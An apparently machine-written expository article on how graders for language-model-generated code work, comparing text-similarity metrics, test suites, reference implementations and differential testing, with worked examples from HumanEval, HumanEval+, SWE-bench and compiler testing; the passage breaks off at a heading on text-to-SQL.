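# Grading generated code with and without a reference implementation

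## What a grader of generated code compares, and with what

A grader of generated code is a procedure that decides whether code written by a language model does what the task requires. It takes a task statement and a candidate, and returns a pass, a fail or a number. The candidate is the generated program or, when the task is to change an existing project, the generated patch. The task statement is usually prose, such as a bug report or the comment at the top of an empty function (in Python, a docstring). The specification is the behaviour that the task statement requires, and it often allows more than one correct output.

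People can grade generated code, and *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) calls human assessment the gold standard. But it is slow and expensive, so nearly all grading at scale is automatic.

### Oracles and their two errors

A grader needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which software testers call a test oracle. In 1981, William Howden described it as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness" (quoted on the testing blog DevelopSense). His examples included tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of requirements. The difficulty of finding a good oracle is known as the "test oracle problem". *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that without an automatic oracle, a human has to judge the program's behaviour.

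An oracle can err in two directions. Suppose the task is to return the position of a largest number in a non-empty list, counting from zero, and the grader has one test:

```python
assert position([3, 7, 7]) == 1                                  # the test
def position(xs): return len(xs) - 1 - xs[::-1].index(max(xs))   # candidate A
def position(xs): return 1                                       # candidate B
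```

The largest number, 7, is at positions 1 and 2, and the task accepts either. Candidate A finds the last occurrence and returns 2, so it meets the specification but fails the test, which accepts only 1. This is a false rejection. Candidate B returns 1 for every list, so it violates the specification but passes, which is a false acceptance. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors a "false alarm" and a "miss", and treats every oracle as a heuristic that will sometimes point to the wrong decision. One more test would probably catch B, but adding tests won't help A unless someone also changes which answers count as correct.

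False acceptances as plain as B's occur in published benchmarks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The task was to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The function still passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem.

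### Why the verdicts matter

Developers compare models by the share of tasks they pass, and changing the grader can change the ranking. Liu and colleagues extended the HumanEval benchmark from fewer than ten tests per problem to about 764, creating HumanEval+. On the same problems, the open model Phind-CodeLlama scored lower than ChatGPT with the original tests (71.3 percent to 73.2 percent) but higher with the extended ones (67.1 percent to 63.4 percent).

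Safety decisions also rely on this kind of score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, as one of several measures of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking catastrophic risks. Some of the tests rejected valid solutions, and some task descriptions were too vague to solve. After reviewers filtered out the suspect tasks, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 to 33.2 percent. An easier mix of tasks may explain part of the rise, though scores also rose within each difficulty level. False rejections had made the model look less capable than it was, and underestimating capability is the worse error in a risk estimate.

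OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the filtered benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. The audit found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

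Grading errors matter even more when the scores are used for training, because the model gets better at whatever earns a high score. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex model from 28.8 to 37.7 percent by training it further on correctly implemented functions. Selecting such functions requires some kind of grader, and one that often accepted wrong programs would have let them into the training data.

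### Two questions that the usual names run together

The terms "execution-based" and "reference-based", which the literature treats as opposing categories of grader, describe different properties. The first refers to whether the grader runs the candidate, and the second to where the expected answer comes from. That answer may come from the specification or from a reference implementation, which is a program that the grader's builder takes as correct.

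People classify ordinary unit tests inconsistently. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) lists running the code on test cases among the "reference-free" methods, while *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021) describes input-output tests as a way to check that the generated program returns the same values as a reference program. The second description is more accurate for most test suites.

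Graders of generated code fall into four kinds, according to what they compare and what they compare it with. The CodeBLEU score (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) is an example of grading by text similarity.

| Kind of grader | Runs the candidate? | Source of the expected answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | No | The text of a reference | CodeBLEU (Ren and colleagues) counts shared tokens, syntax and data flow |
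| Output comparison | Yes | The outputs of a reference | HumanEval+ (Liu and colleagues) runs candidate and reference on the same inputs |
| Behaviour test | Yes | The specification | A check that a sorting function returns the same items in ascending order |
| Reading judge | No | The specification, as the judge understands it | Developers rate snippets from 0 to 4 for helpfulness (Evtikhiev and Sokolov) |

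Real graders can fit more than one row of the table. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024) introduces EvoEval, a benchmark that compares a candidate's outputs with a reference's. The outputs must match exactly, or agree within 10⁻⁶ for floating-point numbers. For problems with several valid solutions, where matching one reference would be too strict, EvoEval uses custom oracles instead. A judge that reads code instead of running it may be a language model, and may also have a reference. *CodeScore* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model of the same name, trained to predict the share of tests a candidate would pass. The model uses the task description, a reference, or both, and never runs the candidate.

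### From text overlap to running tests

The first widespread automatic scores for generated code came from machine translation. BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and asks what share of the candidate's n-grams also occur in a reference text:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

Here *pₙ* is that share for runs of length *n*, *wₙ* is a weight, and *N* is typically 4. *BP* penalises short candidates. For a candidate of length *c* and a reference of length *r*, it is 1 when *c* > *r* and *e*^(1−*r*/*c*) otherwise. Ren and colleagues credit BLEU with making it possible to train and tune translation systems automatically, so it is easy to see why it appealed to people who generated code. Evtikhiev and Sokolov tabulate thirteen code-generation papers and systems from 2016 to 2022, and ten of them reported BLEU.

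Programs punish small differences much more harshly than prose does. Ren and colleagues give the case of a function that should return the mean of an array and returns the wrong variable. Its BLEU score is 95.47 out of 100. They designed CodeBLEU to catch such errors, as a weighted sum of four parts:

- ordinary BLEU;
- a version of BLEU in which language keywords count five times as much as other tokens;
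- the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that the candidate reproduces;
- the share of its data-flow links, which record where each variable's value comes from.

On the faulty mean function the syntax part still gives a perfect 100, and the data-flow part is the one that registers the fault.

A bubble-sort example from Dong and colleagues shows that the repair was not enough. One candidate matches the reference except for one character, an `=` where the comparison needs `>`, so Python cannot run it. The other candidate sorts correctly, though it uses different variable names and stops once the list is in order.

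| Candidate | Sorts the list? | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with one wrong character | No | 0.961 | 0.884 |
| Different names, early stop | Yes | 0.204 | 0.265 |

The same thing happens with real model output as with this hand-picked pair. In *Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis* (2021), two systems wrote code to read from a file, and the clearly worse program got the higher BLEU score, 25.11 against 19.07, because its variable names happened to match the reference. The paper reports that this happened often. Chen and colleagues found that BLEU scores for Codex's correct and incorrect solutions to HumanEval problems overlapped heavily, and concluded that optimising for BLEU is not the same as optimising for correctness. Averaging over many tasks only partly helps. On a set of Python one-liners, Evtikhiev and Sokolov found that when two models' scores were less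 than five points apart, none of six similarity metrics could reliably reproduce human judgement of which model was better.

Comparing generated code with a single reference is unreliable because any reference has an enormous number of equivalents that look different. Some of the differences are trivial. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) mentions `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`. Newer metrics, which compare embeddings, the numerical vectors a neural network uses to represent pieces of code, have the same problem. Naik measured a correlation of only 0.16 between such scores and functional correctness, but 0.72 between the scores and editing effort, meaning how much of the text a programmer would have to change to reach the reference. The scores are therefore useful to a programmer with a half-right draft, but they are a poor measure of correctness.

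The obvious alternative was to run the code, and some researchers had been doing so for years. In SPoC, a dataset of 18,356 C++ programs with line-by-line pseudocode, a candidate had to compile and pass both a public set of tests and a hidden set that the solver never sees. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex in July 2021, made running the code the norm. They wrote its 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problem sets. Each problem has a function signature, a docstring, a working solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The candidates run in a sandbox, which isolates faulty or malicious programs from the host machine.

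HumanEval also popularised a way of scoring repeated attempts. For each problem the model produces *n* samples, of which *c* pass all the tests, and the score estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* samples, drawn from the *n* without replacement, all fail. With five samples, two of them passing, and *k* = 2, the fraction is 3/10, so pass@2 is 0.7. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem, and Codex solved 70.2 percent of the problems when it had 100 attempts at each. The formula treats "passes the tests" as "correct", so false acceptances by the tests raise the score and false rejections lower it.

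Dong and colleagues list the drawbacks of grading code by running it: each task needs its own tests and software dependencies, the runs take computing time, and unknown code can be dangerous. Evtikhiev and Sokolov thought in 2022 that tests would not fully replace similarity metrics yet, since every new setting needs a carefully built dataset. Tests have since replaced those metrics at least for comparing models. In *Evaluation*, a Carnegie Mellon lecture, Fried (2025) traces the field's move from lexical metrics to neural ones and then to test execution. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still grades with pass@1, the single-attempt score, on HumanEval+.

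### The reference behind a test suite

A test that checks output with `==` needs an expected value on the right-hand side. A person can work out this value from the task statement for a few simple cases. More often, a program produces or at least confirms it, and that program is a reference even if nobody describes it as one.

Some graders depend openly on a reference implementation. HumanEval+ uses differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different outputs. Ren and colleagues define "computational accuracy", an earlier execution-based measure, as producing the same outputs as the reference. In SWE-bench, the expected behaviour comes from the gold patch, the human-written change that the project accepted. The tests for an issue fail before that patch is applied and pass afterwards.

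Elsewhere the reference is easy to overlook. HumanEval has one solution per problem, and for four of the problems the tests run that solution on random inputs and compare its output with the generated code's. Yet the table of benchmarks in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, by Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley, marks HumanEval as having tests but no solution. Liu and colleagues inspected the full set of solutions and found 18 defects.

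A test suite built this way copies the reference's mistakes and arbitrary choices. The `1` in the test for the largest number is what the most natural Python solution, `xs.index(max(xs))`, returns, because it finds the first match. The task doesn't specify whether to return the first match or the last. For HumanEval's `incr_list`, which adds one to every element of a list, it hardly matters where the expected value comes from, because every correct program gives the same output for a given list.

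## Deciding whether to require a match or the specified behaviour

The source of the expected answer can change the verdict, depending on how many outputs the task accepts for each input and whether the reference returns one of them.

### Programs that match and programs that satisfy

A specification is a relation between inputs and outputs. It determines a set *D* of allowed inputs and, for each allowed input *x*, a set *S*(*x*) of acceptable outputs. The condition that an input must meet to belong to *D* is the precondition. In the largest-number task the precondition is that the list is not empty, and *S*([3, 7, 7]) is {1, 2}. A reference is a function *r*, which returns just one output for each input. For a candidate *c*, this gives two sets of programs:

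$$\text{Match}(r) = \{\,c : c(x) = r(x) \text{ for every } x \in D\,\}$$

$$\text{Satisfy}(S) = \{\,c : c(x) \in S(x) \text{ for every } x \in D\,\}$$

The programs that match the reference are the same as the programs that satisfy the specification if and only if the reference is right on every allowed input and each allowed input has only one acceptable output. A reference that is wrong on an allowed input matches itself but doesn't satisfy the specification. If an allowed input has a second acceptable output, a program can return that output there, copy the reference everywhere else, and satisfy the specification without matching the reference.

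| Reference on allowed inputs | Acceptable outputs | How the sets relate | Errors from requiring a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all | One per input | Identical | None |
| Right on all | Several for some inputs | Every matching program satisfies, but not the reverse | False rejections |
| Wrong on at least one | Any number | No program is in both | False rejections and false acceptances |

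In the last row, a single bug in the reference leaves the sets with no overlap, because any program that matches the reference on every input also returns its wrong output. Real graders test only a sample of inputs, so the bug affects the verdict only if the sample includes an input that triggers it.

Some researchers include the single-output condition in their definition of correctness. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) call a program correct if it computes the same function as one ground-truth program. They infer that when two generated programs behave differently on an input, at least one is wrong. This follows from their definition but fails for the largest-number task, where two right programs can return 1 and 2 for the same input.

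### Ties, bugs and gaps in a shortest-path task

Suppose the task statement is "Given a graph and two of its nodes, return a shortest path between them as a list of nodes, including both ends." In the test graph, A links to B and C, which both link to D. A fifth node, E, has no links. The table compares a reference with two candidates, one that follows the statement and one that behaves exactly like the reference.

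| Input | Acceptable outputs | Reference | Right candidate | Copying candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | `[A, B]` | `[A, B]` | `[A, B]` | `[A, B]` |
| A to D | `[A, B, D]` or `[A, C, D]` | `[A, B, D]` | `[A, C, D]` | `[A, B, D]` |
| A to A | `[A]` | `[]` | `[A]` | `[]` |
| A to E | Not stated | `None` | Raises an exception | `None` |

Exact comparison fails the right candidate on three of the four inputs and passes the copying candidate on all of them.

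The route from A to D is a problem because two paths are equally short. The usual algorithm, breadth-first search, explores the graph outwards one step at a time. Which path it finds depends on the order in which it visits a node's neighbours, and that order may depend only on how the programmer stored the links.

Suppose there are 20 hidden inputs, three of which have two shortest paths, and the reference is right on all 20. A correct program that breaks ties independently of the reference has an even chance of matching it on each tie, so it passes exact comparison with probability (1/2)³, or 1/8. If all 20 inputs had two shortest paths, the probability would be 1 in 1,048,576.

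Each extra tied input halves a correct program's chance of passing. Taking the best of several attempts hides some of this drop. If a model wrote only correct programs for the version with three tied inputs, and each program broke ties independently, its pass@1 would be 12.5 percent and its pass@10 about 74 percent.

Real programs don't usually break ties at random, though. A candidate will match the reference on every tie if it visits neighbours in the same order, and on no two-way tie if it visits them in the opposite order. If half of a model's correct programs used each order, half would pass, whether there were three two-way ties or twenty. The score would then depend on how conventional the code was as well as whether it worked. A checker, a program that decides whether an output is valid for an input, avoids this by examining the path itself.

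When the start and end are both A, the reference has a bug and returns an empty list, but the statement requires `[A]`. If any of the 20 hidden inputs has the same start and end, every correct program fails, and the 1/8 drops to zero. A program with the same bug can still pass, and will pass if it otherwise behaves like the reference. It might have the bug because its author made the same mistake, or because the model saw the reference during training.

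There is no path from A to E, and the statement doesn't mention unconnected nodes, so a reader can't tell whether its author meant to exclude them or forgot about them. Returning `None` and raising an exception are both reasonable. If the statement had included "you may assume that a path exists", this input would violate the precondition and any behaviour would be acceptable.

A program that ran forever on A to E would be harder to defend. Barr and colleagues use the term "implicit oracle" for general knowledge, for example that a crash is nearly always an error. An implicit oracle needs no specification, though what counts as abnormal varies between systems. A grader could use one to reject the endless loop, but it gives no reason to prefer `None` to an exception.

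A difference from the reference is stronger evidence that the generated code is wrong on some inputs than on others. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this evidence as strongest when the input meets the precondition and the requirement determines the expected behaviour. Otherwise, the paper treats the difference as something to investigate. One study of real patches that it reviews has an "uncertain" label for such cases.

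### The oracle problem and pseudo-oracles

Long before language models wrote code, testers had to test programs whose correct output they didn't know. In 1982 Weyuker discussed "non-testable" programs, including those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place" (quoted by Barr and colleagues). The tester has no known answer to compare with such a program's output.

Davis and Weyuker had proposed a way round this in 1981, which they called a pseudo-oracle. It is a second version of the program, written independently, perhaps by another team or in another programming language. The tester runs both versions on the same input and accepts the result if the outputs agree.

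A grader uses a reference implementation in much the same way, but it counts every disagreement as a failure by the candidate. A disagreement alone shows at most that one of the two programs is wrong, not which one, and if several outputs are acceptable, both may be right. The grader's builder therefore needs some reason beyond the comparison itself to trust the reference.

Engineers of fault-tolerant systems run more than two versions of a program and use the majority output. This protects against a mistake in one version, but not against a mistake that most versions share. A correct version can also be outvoted if it chooses differently from the others between equally valid outputs.

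Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications on oracles, from 1978 to 2012, into four groups:

- **Specified oracles** (317 publications) judge behaviour against a formal specification.
- **Derived oracles** (245) use other evidence, such as documentation, past runs or another version of the program.
- **Implicit oracles** (76) look for obvious faults such as crashes.
- **No automatic oracle** (56) covers ways to reduce the work of human judges.

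In this scheme, a reference implementation and a test written from a prose description are both derived oracles. Both involve inferring what the program should do. A builder who works from a docstring instead of a reference still has to interpret the docstring.

The survey also defines soundness and completeness relative to a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer but is unavailable in all but trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. On allowed inputs, exact comparison with a correct reference is sound, but it is incomplete when more than one output is correct. If the reference has a bug, the comparison isn't sound either. These terms apply here to single outputs, so a sound oracle can still pass a wrong program if no test reaches the fault.

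Barr and colleagues also allow an oracle to have no verdict for some behaviours. That would suit the input A to E, but it isn't an option for a grader that must return a pass or a fail.

### Why a grader cannot check everything

To be certain that a candidate matches the reference on every input, a grader would have to decide whether two programs are equivalent. No algorithm can do this for all programs. To see why, take any program `p`, any input `i` for it, and a reference `r`, and build a new program:

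```python
def t(x):
    p(i)          # run p on i and ignore the result
    return r(x)   # then do what the reference does
```

If `p` finishes normally on `i`, then `t` matches `r` on every input. If `p` runs forever, `t` never returns. So a method that could always decide whether `t` matches `r` could also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

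Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much more general result about programs that list the members of a set of numbers. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide from a program whether its set has the property. The same holds for properties of the functions that programs compute, including both matching a given reference and satisfying a given specification. (In the construction above, `r` could be any program that satisfies the specification.) Undecidability is therefore no reason to prefer one kind of grader to the other.

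Rice noted that special methods exist for particular functions. A grader can also test every allowed input if there are few of them and each run has a time limit.

A grader that requires a match sometimes has to search for a difference between the two programs and stop at some point. Bergadano and Gunetti's *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* observes that once a correct program is available, testing means proving equivalence or collecting evidence for it. Their system approximated an equivalence check by trying inputs until it found a difference or ran out of time. Finding a difference proved that the programs were not equivalent, but after a timeout they could still differ on an untried input.

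Valentin and colleagues ask an easier question, which is how likely two programs are to differ on a typical input, drawn at random from a distribution that represents expected use. Suppose that *n* such inputs reveal no difference. If the programs really differed on more than a fraction *ε* of inputs, the chance of this would be below (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. To keep that chance at or below *δ*, the grader needs

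$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, that is 299 inputs. If none of them shows a difference, the grader can be 95 percent confident that the programs differ on at most 1 percent of inputs drawn in the same way.

This takes little effort, but it can easily miss rare cases. If a test generator picks both ends of a path at random from 1,000 nodes, they will be the same node once in 1,000 inputs on average. A candidate that fails only on those inputs would pass 299 tests about three times in four. A person who read the task statement might well have thought of that case first.

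### The case for a reference

The main argument for a reference is that specifications are often poor. Barr and colleagues say that textual documentation is often partial and ambiguous, and that specifications, if they exist at all, go out of date quickly. Formal specifications are rarer still. They can allow behaviour that is impossible in practice or leave out behaviour that matters, and their abstract results can be hard to compare with a program's actual output.

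A test written from the specification can also be wrong. The survey describes DAISTS, an early system that ran algebraic rules alongside the code they described. One rule was that pushing an item onto a stack and then popping it gives back the original stack, unless the stack was full. If a rule and the code disagreed, either could be wrong. Likewise, someone writing a checker for the shortest-path task might require every path to contain at least one link, and the checker would then reject the correct answer for the path from A to A.

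A reference, by contrast, gives the grader an answer to every question that the prose leaves open. When run on A to E, it returns `None`. It can produce expected outputs for thousands of inputs with no further human work, and its author may have known things about the task that the written description omits. Wu and colleagues accept reference outputs as evidence of intended behaviour, but warn that some of the reference's choices may be incidental to the task.

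The output doesn't show which choices those are. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed textually from the developers' patches, some by changing different places in the code. We can't tell from the count how many of the 45 also behaved differently.

I think the more serious objection is about what the solver knows.

The grader can run the reference, but the solver usually sees only the task statement. A solver whose code raises an exception for A to E has guessed differently from the reference's author, and failing that code measures luck more than skill.

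This objection does not apply if the task is to reproduce an existing program that the solver can inspect or run. Then *S*(*x*) contains only *r*(*x*) by definition, and even the reference's bugs are required behaviour. Regression testing similarly assumes that the previous version of a program implements existing functionality correctly, as Barr and colleagues explain. When the requirements change, the tester needs new expected results for the affected behaviour and can keep the old ones for the rest.

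### Choosing for each input

The builder of a grader can choose separately for each input. In the version with 20 hidden inputs, three of which have ties, the other 17 have one acceptable output each, so exact comparison is fine for them once someone has confirmed that the reference is right.

Without a checker, either the three tied inputs or the task statement must change. One option is to replace the inputs with graphs that have several routes but only one shortest route. Every correct program then gives the same output, and a program that returns a longer path still fails. Another option is to add a rule to the task statement, such as "if there are several shortest paths, return the alphabetically first". Exact comparison is then fair, but a program that finds a shortest path and ignores the rule will fail, so the score partly measures how well instructions are followed.

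For A to E, the builder can add "return `None` if there is no path" to the statement, or drop the input. For A to A, the builder should correct the reference.

The builder can find such inputs before any candidate fails on them by giving two people the task statement, without the reference, and asking each for the expected outputs. If the two disagree, the statement probably has a gap or allows a tie. If they agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference may have a bug. If both agree with the reference, that is weaker evidence that the statement allows only one output, because two people can break a tie in the same conventional way as the reference's author.

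## Running the candidate against a reference program, and checking the reference

Differential testing runs the candidate and a reference on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so the builder doesn't have to write expected outputs by hand. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) presented it as a way to use computer time instead of human effort to design tests and judge their results. It also works for patches, with the gold patch as the reference.

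### From a few inputs to a thousand

In outline, the method for one task is:

```python
def grade(candidate, reference, seeds, allowed, mutate, tries):
    pool = [x for x in seeds if allowed(x)]
    for _ in range(tries):
        x = mutate(random.choice(pool))
        if allowed(x):
            pool.append(x)
    for x in pool:
        if observe(candidate, x) != observe(reference, x):
            return "fail", x
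    return "pass", None
```

The seeds are a few starting inputs, and `allowed` checks the precondition. `observe` runs a program on a fresh copy of the input, with a time limit, and records what the program did.

Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ this way, with a tool called EvalPlus. For each task, they showed ChatGPT the reference and some existing test inputs, and asked for new inputs that would test difficult cases. Asking a model for every input would have been slow and expensive, so they used a simple program to turn the roughly 30 inputs this produced into about 1,000 more. The program makes a small change based on the value's type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1 from it, removes or repeats part of a string, and removes, repeats or alters an item in a list.

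In the largest-number task, the seed `[3, 7]` can become `[3, 8]`, `[3]` or `[3, 7, 7]`. Removing another element turns `[3]` into an empty list, which the precondition excludes. The natural solution raises an exception on that input, so a candidate that returned −1 would fail the comparison even though it broke no rule. Liu and colleagues wrote precondition checks, which they call contracts, by hand for 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, as assertions such as `assert n > 0`.

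A contract does not help with `[3, 7, 7]`, which is a valid input with two right answers. The generator repeats list items, so it will produce many such ties, and a program that returns the last position will almost certainly fail.

### How much "same behaviour" can include

`observe` can record much more than a return value. Challen and Nordick (2025), in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, describe Questioner, a grader for a large introductory programming course. Since 2020 they have written nearly 800 Java and Kotlin questions for it, and it has graded millions of submissions. To pass, a submission must:

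- return a value equal to the reference's;
- throw an exception of the same type whenever the reference throws one;
- print the same text to standard output and standard error;
- change files and other visible state in the same way.

If the question asks for a class, Questioner creates several objects and compares their behaviour after the same history of calls.

Failing a candidate for any difference from the reference is fair in a course where the instructor's solution defines the task, but in a benchmark it can turn the reference author's habits into requirements. If a docstring says only that the function should reject negative numbers, one correct program may raise a `ValueError` and another an `AssertionError`. A benchmark builder can record every difference but fail a candidate only for differences in behaviour that the task statement mentions.

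Questioner uses mutants to set the number of test inputs. A mutant is a copy of the reference with one deliberate small fault, such as `<` changed to `<=`. Questioner generates random inputs until every mutant has behaved differently from the reference at least once. For a question about whether three integers are in strictly increasing order, 21 of the 2⁹⁶ possible inputs were enough to distinguish all nine mutants from the reference.

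When a mutant survives, the question's author has to find out why. The change may be harmless, as when `>` becomes `>=` in a function that returns the largest value in an array. In a function that returns the *position* of the largest value, the same change returns the last such position instead of the first. Questioner would count this mutant as a detected fault, although our largest-number task allows that answer.

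A mutant can also survive because no test input exposes it. Challen and Nordick give the example of a function that returns true only for 88 and 888. A random 32-bit integer matches one of them about once in two billion tries, so the author has to supply both values.

### Why undefined results must stay out

People who test compilers learned early that a difference between two programs' outputs doesn't always mean there is a bug. Each test input for a compiler is a program. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and sets no requirements for certain errors, such as signed integer overflow. Two correct compilers can therefore turn the same test input into programs that print different results.

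To deal with this, McKeeman's system produced a program again whenever two compilers disagreed on it, this time with a check around each arithmetic operation. If a check failed, the system discarded the test.

Csmith generates random C programs that avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options. Csmith analyses each piece of code as it writes it, and wraps risky arithmetic in safe functions. Each finished program prints a checksum of its global variables, which summarises their final state in one number. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs and found bugs in every compiler they tested.

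The precautions matter because the standard can permit contradictory results. For example, some compilers treated `(x+1) > x` as always true, but also computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. A test that depended on this would waste a developer's time in a search for compiler bugs, and in a grader it would fail a correct candidate.

McKeeman's order of work also saves work for a grader's builder. An invalid input does no harm if the candidate and the reference agree on it, so a person can skip writing the precondition and check the validity of only the inputs on which the two programs differ. But a grader that runs unattended, for example during training, needs the precondition in code.

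### HumanEval+ and what became of HumanEval

Liu and colleagues graded 26 models on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, and almost every score was lower on HumanEval+. The largest relative drop was 19.3 percent with one sampled attempt per problem and 28.9 percent with a hundred. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent, so 20 of its 145 solutions that passed HumanEval were wrong on at least one added input.

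Some rankings changed as well. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, which had tied with ChatGPT at 73.2 percent, now led by 64.6 percent to 63.4, a difference of only two problems out of 164. SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, overtook the 6.7-billion-parameter version of InCoder.

Most of the added tests turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected small subsets that kept some property of the full suite, always including the original tests. The results for GPT-4 show how much the choice of property mattered:

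| Tests kept | Average per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval (counting random comparisons) | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Enough to take the same branches in the code | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Enough to detect the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs from other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

The combined subset is 47 times smaller than the full suite and nearly as strict. Tests selected only for branch coverage caught few of GPT-4's errors. The best single criterion was whether a test caught mistakes that other models had made. A subset chosen that way may miss new kinds of mistakes, so it makes sense to rebuild it periodically using incorrect programs from current models.

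HumanEval is no longer very informative about strong models. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) tested frontier models on 24 of its problems and found only 22 faulty programs in 360. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on code quality, treats HumanEval+ and the similar MBPP+ as "legacy anchors" for comparison with earlier work.

The solutions have also leaked into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which a base model (one that has had no training beyond predicting text) answers one HumanEval problem and then continues writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other problems from the set, in order, with their reference solutions and even a typo. Over many runs it reproduced 96.3 percent of the problems, compared with 9.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100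 to 3.66 if leaked problems earn no credit. This correction is harsh because the model might have solved some of them anyway, but the original score is clearly not evidence of skill.

### What 764 matching outputs prove

The reasoning that gave 299 inputs for a 1 percent disagreement rate also works in reverse. If *n* independently drawn inputs show no difference, then with 95 percent confidence the programs disagree on less than a fraction *p* of inputs, where

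$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 764 inputs, that is about 0.4 percent.

EvalPlus inputs don't meet the condition, because they are derived from about 30 seeds and inputs from the same seed tend to be similar. For example, if a seed contains large positive numbers, every input derived from it may miss a fault that appears only for negative numbers. In the extreme case where the inputs from each seed either all reveal a fault or all miss it, 764 inputs provide only as much evidence as 30, and the bound rises to about 10 percent.

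The inputs also don't represent ordinary use. ChatGPT was instructed to find difficult cases, which helps expose faults but makes *p* the disagreement rate on the generator's own mixture of inputs. The rate on a user's mixture could be much higher or lower.

The bound can mislead even when the inputs are independent. A candidate that disagrees with the reference on 0.4 percent of inputs still passes about one time in twenty, so a training run that samples many such candidates will reward some of them.

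### Faults in the reference

Reference programs are common. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reports that 89.1 percent of the code benchmarks it surveyed supply reference code. Their bugs can stay invisible for years. HumanEval's task 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid, and its reference includes these lines:

```python
if has_30_days(month) and day < 1 or day > 30: return False
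```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so this line rejects any date with a day above 30, such as 31 December 1999, whatever the month. None of HumanEval's original tests revealed the bug, so correct candidates still passed. If Liu and colleagues had used this program to produce expected outputs for hundreds of new dates, a single date on the 31st would have made every correct candidate fail.

They therefore rewrote and tested all 164 solutions before extending the tests. They found the 18 defects through differential testing of the new solutions against the old ones. Ten were logic errors like this one, five were unhandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three made programs too slow for inputs of reasonable size.

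In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) ran the original solutions against HumanEval+ and found that 17 failed. He then compared disputed programs from this and other benchmarks with the written requirements. Among the programs his tests led him to set aside, he confirmed 19 defects. For eight others, the requirement left the input or the answer unspecified, and for three, the expected output was wrong.

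Comparing a candidate with a reference program can miss a defect that both share. A solution from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, passed the extended MBPP+ tests because the MBPP+ reference had the same defect. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, and they suggest this is because compilers differ so much internally. Two short Python functions for the same task differ much less.

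Farrag studied language models as code reviewers, and faulty references distorted the study's main measurement. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, six models appeared to reject 16.0 percent of correct programs. Farrag then checked the rejected programs and found that many had real defects. This lowered the figure to 5.9 percent, or 8.7 percent if programs that fail only at numeric limits still count as correct.

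### Text-to-SQL: one input per task

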